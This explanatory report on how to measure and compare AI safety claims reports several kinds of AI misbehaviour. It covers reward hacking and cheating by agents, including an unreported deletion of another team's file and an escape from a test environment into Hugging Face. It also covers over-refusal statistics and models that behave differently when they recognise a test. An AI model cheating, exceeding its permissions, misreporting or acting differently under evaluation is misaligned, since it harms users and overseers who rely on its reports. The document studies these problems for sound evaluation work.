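The criteria so far concern harmful requests, but an agent can also misbehave while carrying out an innocent one. It may cheat by exploiting a loophole to get credit for a task without doing it properly, which researchers often call reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, links this problem to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. If a flaw in a training task lets the model earn the reward without doing the work, the model may learn to exploit the flaw.

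Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. Deception is harder to count, because a false statement may be an honest mistake. The evaluator needs evidence that the agent had the correct information, such as a log showing that a software test failed just before the agent reported that it had passed.

The main argument for measuring cheating on everyday work, quoted in Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026), is that it may predict behaviour when more is at stake. There is some evidence for this. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from InternetUA, describes research from August 2026 in which Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. It also describes a July incident in which a group of OpenAI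 agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, on 1 December 2026. Its 17 benchmarks cover subjects such as cheating, sycophancy and help with chemical weapons. The company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes the tests harder to game, but outsiders have to take Gray Swan's word that the items are fair.

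*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a cheating test that puts each agent through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the task's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

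Among the 20 models with results, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. Rates can also differ widely within one company, as Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0 percent of runs.

Each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, which can hide a concentrated problem. An agent that cheats in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 also averages 0.8 percent (20 ÷ 25). A customer whose work resembles that scenario would see cheating far more often than the average rate.

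OpenAI's good results also apply only to particular versions of its models. In mid-2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on software tasks than the other public models it had tested in the same environment, as the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reported. By November, a later model, GPT-6.2 Sol, had a cheating rate of 1.1 percent on Gray Swan's test. OpenAI may have largely fixed the problem, or Gray Swan's scenarios may have fewer loopholes than METR's tasks did. To find out, someone would have to run the same version on both tests. Until then, neither result supports a general statement about whether "OpenAI's agents" cheat.

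A low rate of cheating can also mean that the tasks were easy. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with built-in shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the function that scores the work. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only when the model can find an honest solution. Evaluators should therefore include some tasks that the models can barely do or cannot do at all.

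The environment also affects how often agents cheat. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes that made the shortcuts harder to use cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 percent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The agents still succeeded at their tasks as often as before. Such changes protect customers with little downside, but in a comparison they could produce a large difference between two agents equally prone to cheating if only one of them worked in the stricter environment.

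An agent that gives up at the first difficulty will rarely cheat. The evaluator can identify such agents by reporting both the share of tasks each agent completed honestly and the share in which it cheated.

### Usefulness, cost and delay

Safeguards can make a system less useful by causing over-refusal, and the effect compounds when a task takes several requests. Suppose a research program sends ten requests to a model in sequence and stops at the first refusal. If the model refuses 2 percent of such requests, and the refusals are independent, about 18 percent of runs will not finish (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Weidener and colleagues describe this problem in protein design and cite a study in which three of six frontier models refused every task.

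Safeguards can also make answers worse without causing a refusal. To measure the whole effect, the evaluator gives the system ordinary work with the safeguards on and again with them off. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) shows one form such a check can take. Scale, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, gave extra safety training to NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, then measured the result on FORTRESS, its own benchmark of 500 dangerous requests and 500 harmless lookalikes. FORTRESS scores risk and over-refusal separately, each out of 100, and lower scores are better.

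The first stage of training reduced the risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 without adding refusals. Later stages reduced it to 15.3, but by the end the over-refusal score had risen from 8.0 to 12.5. A developer that published only the risk scores would leave out the increase in over-refusal, and one that stopped after the first stage would have a less safe but perhaps more useful model.

Scale also reports that the model's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science did not drop. That is reassuring about general ability, but most science questions are probably unrelated to what the safeguards restrict. A developer that wants to report "no loss of usefulness" can always find a test like this. The bank would learn more by testing the model on a few hundred real questions about blocked cards and suspicious payments.

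Safeguards cost money when they need extra computing, for example when a filter reads every message or a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. After the safety training, Nemotron's risk score was 15.3 with its reasoning mode on and 38.1 with it off. Reasoning takes time, and customers usually pay for the reasoning text. A developer could therefore advertise the safety of one mode and the speed and price of the other, so the evaluator should take the figures for all six criteria from the same settings.

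Measuring delay requires looking at the slowest replies as well as the average, and the evaluator can report the two separately. If a second check delays one reply in twenty by a minute, the average delay is only three seconds, but the affected customers may well have left. One-off costs, such as training, also belong on a separate line and can be small. Scale spent about $186 on computing to train another Nemotron model not to profile people by traits such as religion. The model then declined 59 percent of such requests, up from 8 percent.

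The cost that safeguards impose on an attacker is a different measure, by which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four models.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

When two systems are compared on six criteria, each will often do better on some of them. An index ranks the systems by combining their results into one score. One earlier comparison, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), ran the same five safety benchmarks on 24 models because each developer was reporting its own narrow selection of benchmarks.

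Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes the index as a measure of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines five evaluations and covered 56 models at launch. Four are public: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether models still refuse when someone uses common tricks to get round their refusals.

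The harmful and harmless requests concern the same types of harm. The index records the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses and the percentage of harmless ones that it answers. It combines the two percentages in a "refusal-weighted mean", which gives refusals more weight because the harms are so serious. Artificial Analysis also plots the scores against its measure of general ability, so readers can compare models of similar capability.

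For now, the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. These include cyberattacks, child abuse, self-harm and chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The company deliberately left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. It lists deception and sycophancy as subjects for future versions. A high score is therefore evidence about the first two criteria, harmful compliance and over-refusal, but not about how a model behaves as an agent.

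Companies in the industry helped choose this scope. The index appeared alongside a list of risks that Artificial Analysis developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft, and it names 24 other partners, including Scale, Gray Swan and Hugging Face. NVIDIA and Microsoft had already published a white paper on the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced the white paper in October. Some of the partners have an interest in how models score. NVIDIA makes the Nemotron models and trained one of them on safety data written by Scale, which also wrote FORTRESS. Training data and test items from the same company may resemble each other, in which case Nemotron's improvement on FORTRESS would overstate its improvement elsewhere.

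Scores depend partly on how the models are run. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' own services, but runs open-weight models itself, without a separate safety filter. Its reason is that a motivated attacker would encounter the models in these forms. This is sensible for judging misuse, but a closed model's score may include the effect of a filter, while an open-weight model's score reflects only its training. A company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filter could reasonably expect a lower rate of harmful answers than the index shows.

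### How the formula affects the ranking

"Refusal-weighted mean" could describe several formulas, which can give different scores. Let *R* be the percentage of harmful requests that a system refuses and *C* the percentage of harmless requests that it answers. If refusals count twice as much as answers, the weighted arithmetic mean is (2*R* + *C*) / 3. The weighted harmonic mean is 3 / (2/*R* + 1/*C*), which approaches zero as either percentage does.

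The last column of the table uses a third method, Youden's J, which is the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless requests refused. All five systems are invented.

| System | *R* | *C* | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 67 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 100 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Lax | 50 | 95 | 65 | 59 | 45 |
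| Cautious | 100 | 55 | 85 | 79 | 55 |
| Balanced | 83 | 85 | 84 | 84 | 68 |

The arithmetic mean gives 67 points to a system that refuses everything, while the harmonic mean gives it zero. The arithmetic mean therefore ranks that system above the lax one, which does some useful work. It also ranks first the cautious system, which turns away nearly half of its legitimate users. The harmonic mean and Youden's J both rank the balanced system first.

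The harmonic mean may still be the wrong choice. If the harmful requests were for biological weapons, many people would prefer the cautious system, which refused all of them, to the balanced one, which answered 17 percent. But the arithmetic mean would also let a developer offset several points of harmful compliance by answering more harmless questions, and few people would accept that for weapons.

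The weights can matter as much as the formula. Scale Labs' *FORTRESS* page lists older results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a risk score of 14.09 and an over-refusal score of 21.8, and for OpenAI's o1, with scores of 21.69 and 5.2. Suppose we subtract each score from 100 to get measures of safety and usefulness, then take their weighted arithmetic mean. If safety counts twice as much as usefulness, o1 leads by 83.8 to 83.3, but if it counts three times as much, Claude leads by 84.0 to 82.4. Both weightings put safety first, and the test results give no basis for choosing between them, so an index score is hard to interpret without its exact weights and formula.

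Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J in *RefusalBench* to measure how well models distinguish between levels of risk, because the overall refusal rate had proved misleading. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787 out of a perfect 1, but came only seventh by overall refusal rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65 percent lower than earlier versions. It was no better at detecting the riskier requests and had apparently become more cautious about harmless research. However, J counts refusing the riskiest requests as a success, and many of these requests could come from legitimate scientists. A laboratory that studies toxins might therefore rank the models differently.

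### One score or several

The best argument for an index is that people need to make decisions, and a purchasing manager choosing among 56 models is unlikely to read 17 scores for each. An index with a fixed formula also stops a developer from advertising whichever score makes its product look best.

But an average can hide a serious weakness. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found that models gave safe answers 95.7 percent of the time on average in tests about misinformation, but only 24.3 percent in tests about privacy and impersonation. The mean of the two is 60 percent, which is far from both results. A company that handles medical records would care mostly about the privacy result, and privacy is one of the subjects the Safety Index leaves for later.

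Gray Swan publishes a separate score for each test, so a reader can see where a model is weak. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, for example, scored 18.6 percent for cheating, 17.0 percent for sycophancy and 30.7 percent for dark patterns, which steer users towards choices they would not otherwise make. Separate scores can still give a clear winner. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than Gemini 4 Neon on help with chemical weapons (1.4 against 5.7 percent), help with biological weapons (2.9 against 6.2 percent) and cheating (0.8 against 8.0 percent), so it would win on those three tests under any weighting.

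Missing results make models harder to compare. In early December, Gray Swan's tracker listed 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8 for Gemini 4 Neon, so at least half of Astra's scores had no matching Neon score. An evaluator who averaged all the results for each model would be comparing averages from different sets of tests.

Separate scores are better than an index for checking a developer's claim, because the claim names a particular harm and an index mixes that harm with others. An index is more useful for narrowing a long list of models to a few to test more closely. To choose among those, a buyer can set a limit for each criterion and take the cheapest system that meets them all. The bank might accept at most 2 percent harmful compliance, 5 percent over-refusal and no failures at the highest level of severity. It then doesn't have to decide how many refused customers it would accept to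 prevent one phishing email. However, a system that misses one limit by a tenth of a point fails no matter how well it does on the others, and the bank will be tempted to move the limit for a product it already likes, so it should write the limits down before it sees any scores.

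## How the benchmark, the judge and the test setting change the result

A chatbot can stay within the bank's limit of 2 percent harmful compliance on one phishing test and exceed it on another. The result depends on which requests the evaluator sends, how the judge scores the replies, and whether the test covers the finished product or only the model inside it. It may also depend on whether the model detects that it is being tested. Several studies from 2026 measured the size of these effects.

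### One set of answers, five scorers

An evaluator can separate a benchmark's requests from its scorer, which consists of the judge and its instructions, scale and threshold. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) did this with five popular benchmarks and paired every set of requests with every scorer, producing 25 combinations, five of which were the original benchmarks. All five benchmarks take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI providers, so one might expect them to agree.

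The researchers tested 13 open models. Four were standard chat models, three were "abliterated" models, altered to stop refusing requests, and six were popular models with further training, some of it in finance or medicine. Each model answered each request once, and all five scorers judged that same answer, so any difference between the scorers comes from the scoring rather than variation in the models' answers.

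The table shows how the scorers judged the models' answers to the requests in one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer | What it counts as unsafe | Answers counted as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any reply that gives some level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A reply that doesn't refuse and is specific and convincing | about 45% |
| HarmEval | A reply that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
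| HEx-PHI | A reply that clearly goes along with a request that breaks the policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | A reply with specific harmful details | about 12% |

The highest figure is eight times the lowest, although the text is the same. Neither scorer is necessarily wrong. For example, if a user asks how data breaches expose private information, a general explanation answers the question but may contain nothing a criminal could use.

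The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also rated nearly every answer to the other benchmarks' requests as unsafe. Its scores barely differed between models, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out when they compared models. They warn that a judge can become unreliable as models change, because newer models give longer and more hedged replies than those its makers tested it on.

To find out whether the requests or the scorer mattered more, researchers held one fixed and swapped the other. A model's unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points across scorers, compared with 9.9 points across sets of requests. With a spread of 15.5 points, a model that averages 30 percent could easily get 15 percent from one scorer and 45 percent from another.

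The evidence that scorers matter more than requests is weak. The pattern held for 8 of the 13 models, with a p-value of 0.05, meaning a gap this large would appear about one time in twenty even if there were no real difference. The gap was also smaller among the standard chat models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive, and a cautious reader might conclude only that the scorer deserves as much attention as the requests do.

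Results from JailbreakBench's strict scoring rule varied by only 5.6 points as the requests changed, while those from the HarmEval and StrongREJECT scorers varied by about 14. The scorers disagreed most about answers to HarmEval's requests, which were selected because they sounded toxic. They agreed most about answers to requests chosen because they had specific answers. For a phishing test, these results favour requests such as "write an email from this bank asking for a password" over "tell me how scams work", and a scoring rule that counts only usable emails.

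### How far the rankings move

A strict scorer lowers every model's unsafe rate, which does little harm to a comparison if the models stay in the same order. The order mostly stayed the same at the top and bottom of the ranking. Google's Gemma-2 was among the three safest models under every combination, and two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe.

The order was much less stable in the middle of the ranking. WiroAI-Finance, a model with further training in finance, spanned nine of the 13 rank positions, depending on the benchmark and scorer. The medical model Meditron3 and another finance model each spanned six. So one benchmark may be enough to distinguish a careful model from one that never refuses, but a buyer is more likely to be choosing between products that rank close together, and the choice of test could change which of those ranks higher.

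### Whether two benchmarks measure the same harm

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Researchers can check one aspect of it by comparing rankings.

Suppose two exam boards each set a maths paper and a history paper for the same pupils. If the maths papers really test maths, the two boards' maths rankings should be more alike than the maths and history rankings from a single board. If a board's maths and history rankings are nearly identical, its papers may mostly be testing something else, such as reading speed.

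The psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed this check in 1959. Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied it to benchmarks that rank AI models on different harms. The convergent correlation measures how closely different benchmarks agree on the ranking for the same harm. The discriminant correlation measures how closely the rankings for different harms agree within one benchmark. A harm passes if its convergent correlation is higher than its discriminant correlation.

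| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
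| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only the first four harms pass, and by margins so small that they could easily be due to chance. The values in the right-hand column are also high, which suggests that each benchmark largely measures a general willingness to answer harmful requests. The three abliterated models probably strengthen this pattern, since they answer almost anything and so rank near the bottom for most harms.

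Models' privacy rankings on one benchmark do little to predict their rankings on another. Many of the requests on which scorers disagreed are borderline. For example, a user might ask how "I could" get someone's personal details over the phone, and the model might reply in general terms. One scorer may give more weight to the user's stated intent, and another to how specific the reply is. The failures at the bottom of the table are much clearer than these borderline cases.

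A single benchmark therefore gives more support to a developer's claim to be safer on fraud than to the same claim about privacy. But Khan and Hadfield-Menell describe their analysis of harms as exploratory. They matched categories by name, so matched categories may contain different requests. The models were also small (the four standard ones have 7 to 9 billion parameters), and larger models might be ranked more consistently. Each scorer combines a judge model, instructions and a threshold, and the study cannot show which caused the disagreement.

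### The form of the question

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In one experiment, five models answered the same 220 questions twice, once by choosing from a list of answers and once by writing their own. The table gives the percentage of safe or correct answers.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
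|---|---|---|
| BBQ (avoiding social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Resisting sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The form of the question changed the three safety scores by about 5 to 20 percentage points and changed which model came first. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in multiple choice, with 57.1 percent against 42.1 percent for Opus 4.6. When the models wrote their own answers, Opus led with 75.0 percent to GPT-5.2's 60.0 percent.

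A simple program read the multiple-choice answers, while an AI judge scored the written ones, so part of the gap may come from the judge. These figures therefore don't show that a model becomes less sycophantic without answer options. An evaluator who compares one company's multiple-choice score with another's open-ended score could be measuring mostly the difference between the two methods.

A small error in the scoring software can make the difference between two systems look much larger than it is. In a side experiment, a program looked for a single capital letter as the model's answer and mistook the word "I", as in "I can determine that", for option I. The measured gap between two agent frameworks was 48 points, and it fell to 15 after Gringras corrected the program. Gringras found the error by reading the raw answers, which is a good reason for any evaluator to read a sample of them.

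### The same models inside three scaffolds

The main experiment in Gringras's study tested six models on four benchmarks. These covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and the balance between refusing unsafe requests and answering safe ones. Each model answered directly and inside three scaffolds. With the ReAct scaffold, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools, such as a calculator. With the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it. The map-reduce scaffold splits the question into smaller ones, has the model answer each separately, and combines the answers.

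Gringras registered the hypotheses in advance and analysed 60,112 scored responses. On average, 75.9 percent were safe when the models answered directly, 75.1 percent with ReAct and 75.0 percent with the multi-agent scaffold. With map-reduce, the rate was 68.6 percent, which is 7.3 percentage points lower than with direct answers (95 percent confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). That is about one more unsafe response for every 14 questions.

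Part of the fall probably comes from the test format. Three of the four benchmarks used multiple choice, and when map-reduce split up a question, the copies of the model that worked on the pieces usually didn't see the answer options. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions about bias and truthfulness. Four of five models then recovered between 40 and 91 percent of what they had lost, but Llama 4 recovered nothing. A company that uses this scaffold would still get the worse answers, but it couldn't conclude that the scaffold had weakened the model's safety training.

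Individual models' scores also changed much more than the average, and in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0 to 32.2 percent and Llama 4 rose from 11.0 to 29.8 percent. An evaluator who tested Llama 4 in this scaffold and expected the same change in Opus would have been wrong about both its direction and its size.

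A scaffold can improve a benchmark score while making some behaviour worse. With a map-reduce scaffold, GPT-5.2 refused 37.1 percent of safe requests, down from 57.1 percent, but Llama 4 refused 83.2 percent of unsafe requests, down from 94.4 percent.

These numbers may not apply directly to commercial agents, because the scaffolds were basic versions that Gringras wrote for the study, without web search or memory. In a small test on 50 questions, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lost 28 points, while a map-reduce chain from LangChain, a widely used agent framework, lost 4. The LangChain version gave every copy of the model the full question. Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, helped to build the test software. Leaving it out reduces the average fall from 7.3 to 5.6 points, so the main result doesn't depend on it. The study did not cover help with weapons or cyberattacks, where the effects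 might be larger or smaller.

### The reliability of a combined score

If rankings change with the benchmark and the scaffold, a developer might suggest averaging over several of each. Whether that works depends on how much of the difference between the averages would remain if someone repeated the exercise with other benchmarks and scaffolds. The generalizability coefficient, *G*, estimates this share:

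*G* = *V*(models) / (*V*(models) + *V*(error))

*V*(models) is the variance between the models' underlying averages, and *V*(error) is the variance from the particular benchmarks and scaffolds in the test. A *G* of 1 means the models would keep the same relative scores in a new set of tests, while a *G* of 0 means their averages don't help predict which model would do better.

Gringras estimated *G* at 0.251, so about a quarter of the variance in the average scores reflected lasting differences between models. The estimated *V*(models) was about 0.00069, a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. Given *G*, the error must have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. The choice of tests alone could therefore put one model four or five points ahead of another.

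The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.879, which covers everything from a useless average to a very good one. The interval is this wide mainly because the calculation used only five models. It left out Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had no valid sycophancy results. Small changes in the method also moved the estimate a lot. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and 0.37 with all six models.

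The study's data are not enough to tell whether this particular combined safety score is reliable, which is a good reason not to base a release decision on it. They don't show that combined safety scores in general are unreliable, and the result doesn't carry over to other indexes such as the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which uses different benchmarks and covers far more models. A low *G* doesn't necessarily mean that the tests are poor, because *G* also falls when the models are nearly equal in safety.

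More tests would probably help. Gringras projected that *G* would rise to 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds, but the projection starts from the same uncertain estimate. This uncertainty is another reason to report each benchmark separately.

### The product and the model inside it

Researchers usually test a model through its API, which lets their software send requests directly to the developer's servers. Most people use a finished product, such as the ChatGPT website, whose hidden instructions, moderation and search tools can change the model's answers.

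Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, compared GPT-5.3 Instant's answers through the API and on the website. They used 401 questions from BBQ and SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. They asked each question three times in each setting, with web search on and off, for a total of 4,812 responses. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

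| Setting | BBQ | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| API, no search | 81.9% | 88.5% |
| Website, no search | 79.1% | 85.9% |
| API with search | 77.8% | 80.6% |
| Website with search | 75.9% | 84.4% |

Search made the answers less accurate in every case. On SafetyBench, the API was more accurate than the website without search but less accurate with it. The gaps between the API and the website on BBQ were small enough to be due to chance.

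A model can answer the same question differently each time, so some of the variation has nothing to do with the product. In the least consistent setting, the three answers to a question did not all match for 21 percent of the questions. Encarnación and colleagues therefore compared the disagreement within each setting with the disagreement between settings. On BBQ without search, two API answers to the same question differed 8.9 percent of the time, and two website answers differed 10.0 percent of the time. An API answer and a website answer differed 13.0 percent of the time, so the product apparently added some variation.

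The sources differed far more than the answers. With search on, the API and the website shared only about 4 percent of their cited web pages. A test of whether a chatbot relies on trustworthy medical sites would therefore need to use the product itself, even if both versions usually give the same answer.

The whole study produced only six refusals, spread over four questions, which is too few to compare. The model never refused the same question in all three runs of a setting. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. Six refusals are weak evidence that users can get past ChatGPT's safeguards this way, but they are a reason to send each harmful request more than once.

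The study covers one model family in one week. Both benchmarks are public, so the model may have seen some of the questions in training. A filter that blocks phishing emails could produce a much larger difference between product and API than these questions did. The evaluator should test the customer-service chatbot as customers use it if the developer's safety claim is about that chatbot, but the bank needs the API's results if it plans to build its own service on the API.

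### Models that recognise a test

All these comparisons assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, which may not hold if it can tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model developers scored highest in its family.

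A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or act on it. The evidence on whether models behave differently when tested is mixed. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) added different introductions to the same harmful requests and sent them to 35 open models. Average compliance fell from 18.0 to 13.2 percent when the introduction said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2 percent when it said that the situation was real. The models may therefore be responding to any suggestion that the answer matters, rather than to being observed.

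The result of this experiment also depended on the judge. An AI judge found 21 significant effects among 140 combinations of model and introduction, while a program that searched for certain keywords found one.

Recognising a test can make a model look worse as well as better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied behaved worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence, for example, might ignore a warning that it would respect in real use.

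The newest models may respond more strongly to being told they are in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. Adding one line telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that its environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which it cheated from 34 to 7 percent. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment used a single environment designed to tempt the model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

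Developers have begun to report how often their models recognise tests, but readers can't tell from this alone how to adjust the scores. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found awareness of being tested appeared to influence a choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue a judgement on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

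The main danger in a comparison is that one system recognises the test more often than the other. The evaluator can check for this by running some of the requests twice, once unchanged and once with a note that they are part of a safety test. If one system's failure rate changes much more than the other's, the difference between their ordinary scores may partly reflect how they respond to tests. A small change does not rule this out, because the system may have recognised the test both times.

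### What to fix and what to report

An evaluator can't remove these effects, but can fix the main choices before the test and show how much the result depends on them. Using at least two benchmarks for each harm will show whether the result depends on one set of requests. For harms such as privacy, where benchmarks rank the systems differently, people should also read a sample of the replies. At least two judges should score the same saved replies, so that any difference in scores comes from the judging. The main test should run each request several times in the configuration that customers get, including its scaffold, filters and search settings.

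The published report should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the scoring. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend reporting the judge model and its version, its instructions and examples, the scale, the threshold, the evidence that the judge is accurate, and how the scores are added up. They also recommend saying which other benchmarks and scorers the evaluator considered, since a developer could otherwise publish only the favourable ones.

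A sensitivity table shows the main result and how much it changes when the evaluator varies one choice at a time. This invented example tests the claims that the chatbot's failure rate is at most 2 percent and that it is at least 3 percentage points lower than its rival's.

| Test | Chatbot | Rival | Chatbot's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 2% | 6% | 4 points |
| Second phishing benchmark | 3% | 7% | 4 points |
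| Second judge | 5% | 8% | 3 points |
| API instead of the finished product | 6% | 7% | 1 point |
| Partial answers count as failures | 9% | 8% | −1 point |

The claim that the chatbot meets the 2 percent limit is weak, because it holds only in the main test. Its lead over the rival is better supported, because it remains when the benchmark or the judge changes. The last row suggests that the chatbot often gives part of a phishing email where the rival refuses outright, and someone should read those replies to see whether a criminal could use them. A bank that plans to build its own service on the API should use the fourth row, where most of the lead disappears.

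## Comparing failure rates between systems

Suppose an evaluator reports that the chatbot wrote a usable phishing email for 2 percent of requests and its rival did so for 6 percent. The lower rate alone doesn't show that the chatbot is safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft, gives two conditions that together justify comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and the estimates must be accurate (measurement validity).

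### The drug-trial analogy

Chouldechova and colleagues explain the conditions with an imaginary drug trial. After three years, 65 percent of patients on a new drug are alive, compared with 40 percent of those on the standard treatment. These figures describe only the patients in the trial. To say that the drug is better, the researchers must treat them as estimates of survival rates among everyone with the disease. Their conclusion is about those unknown population rates, which are called estimands.

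Now suppose the researchers counted survivors after two years for the new drug but after three years for the standard treatment. More people survive two years than three, so the drug could look effective even if it did nothing. Recruiting more patients would make both estimates more precise but wouldn't fix this. The estimands don't match, so the comparison fails the first condition. It would fail the second condition if the hospital lost touch with many patients on the new drug and recorded them as alive.

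A medical researcher would be unlikely to make the first mistake, but Chouldechova and colleagues found its equivalent in well-known studies of attacks on AI systems.

### Specifying the estimand

To check whether two rates have the same estimand, an evaluator has to write down the quantity each one estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues do this with a three-part threat model. In computer security, a threat model describes who might attack a system and how.

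| Part | What it specifies | Example for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion (*s*) | Which replies count as failures | An email that imitates a real organisation and asks for a password or a payment |
| Distribution of goals (*D*) | Which harmful requests matter, and how common each one is | All requests for phishing emails from members of the public |
| Conditions (*C*) | The attacker's access, knowledge and resources | A person without technical training who uses the standard settings and tries up to five times |

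The evaluator never observes the success criterion or the distribution of goals directly, but approximates the first with the judge and the second with a sample of test requests. Either approximation can be poor. The evaluator also needs a rule for combining individual results into one rate, such as counting a request as a failure if any of the five tries produces a usable email.

Two tests can estimate the same quantity with different materials. For example, a Canadian test in English and French needs different requests in each language. A test can also stop measuring the same thing if a developer trains a new version of its system on the test's questions.

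Rates for different harms are especially hard to compare. If a chatbot fails on 2 percent of fraud requests and 10 percent of medical ones, it may be weaker on medicine, or the medical requests may be harder to recognise as dangerous. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. The rates would be comparable if both sets of requests came from real use, because they would then measure how often each kind of request succeeds in practice.

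Test requests also may not represent the harm they are meant to test. In a large study of attacks, Chu and colleagues reported a success rate above 80 percent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political activities that OpenAI's policy prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests behind this figure and judged that complying would clearly break the policy in one case, clearly would not in two, and was borderline in the other seven. Several were only questions about whether the model could do something, such as write policy proposals for an unnamed candidate. A high success rate on these requests is therefore weak evidence that the models were unsafe.

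### The number of tries

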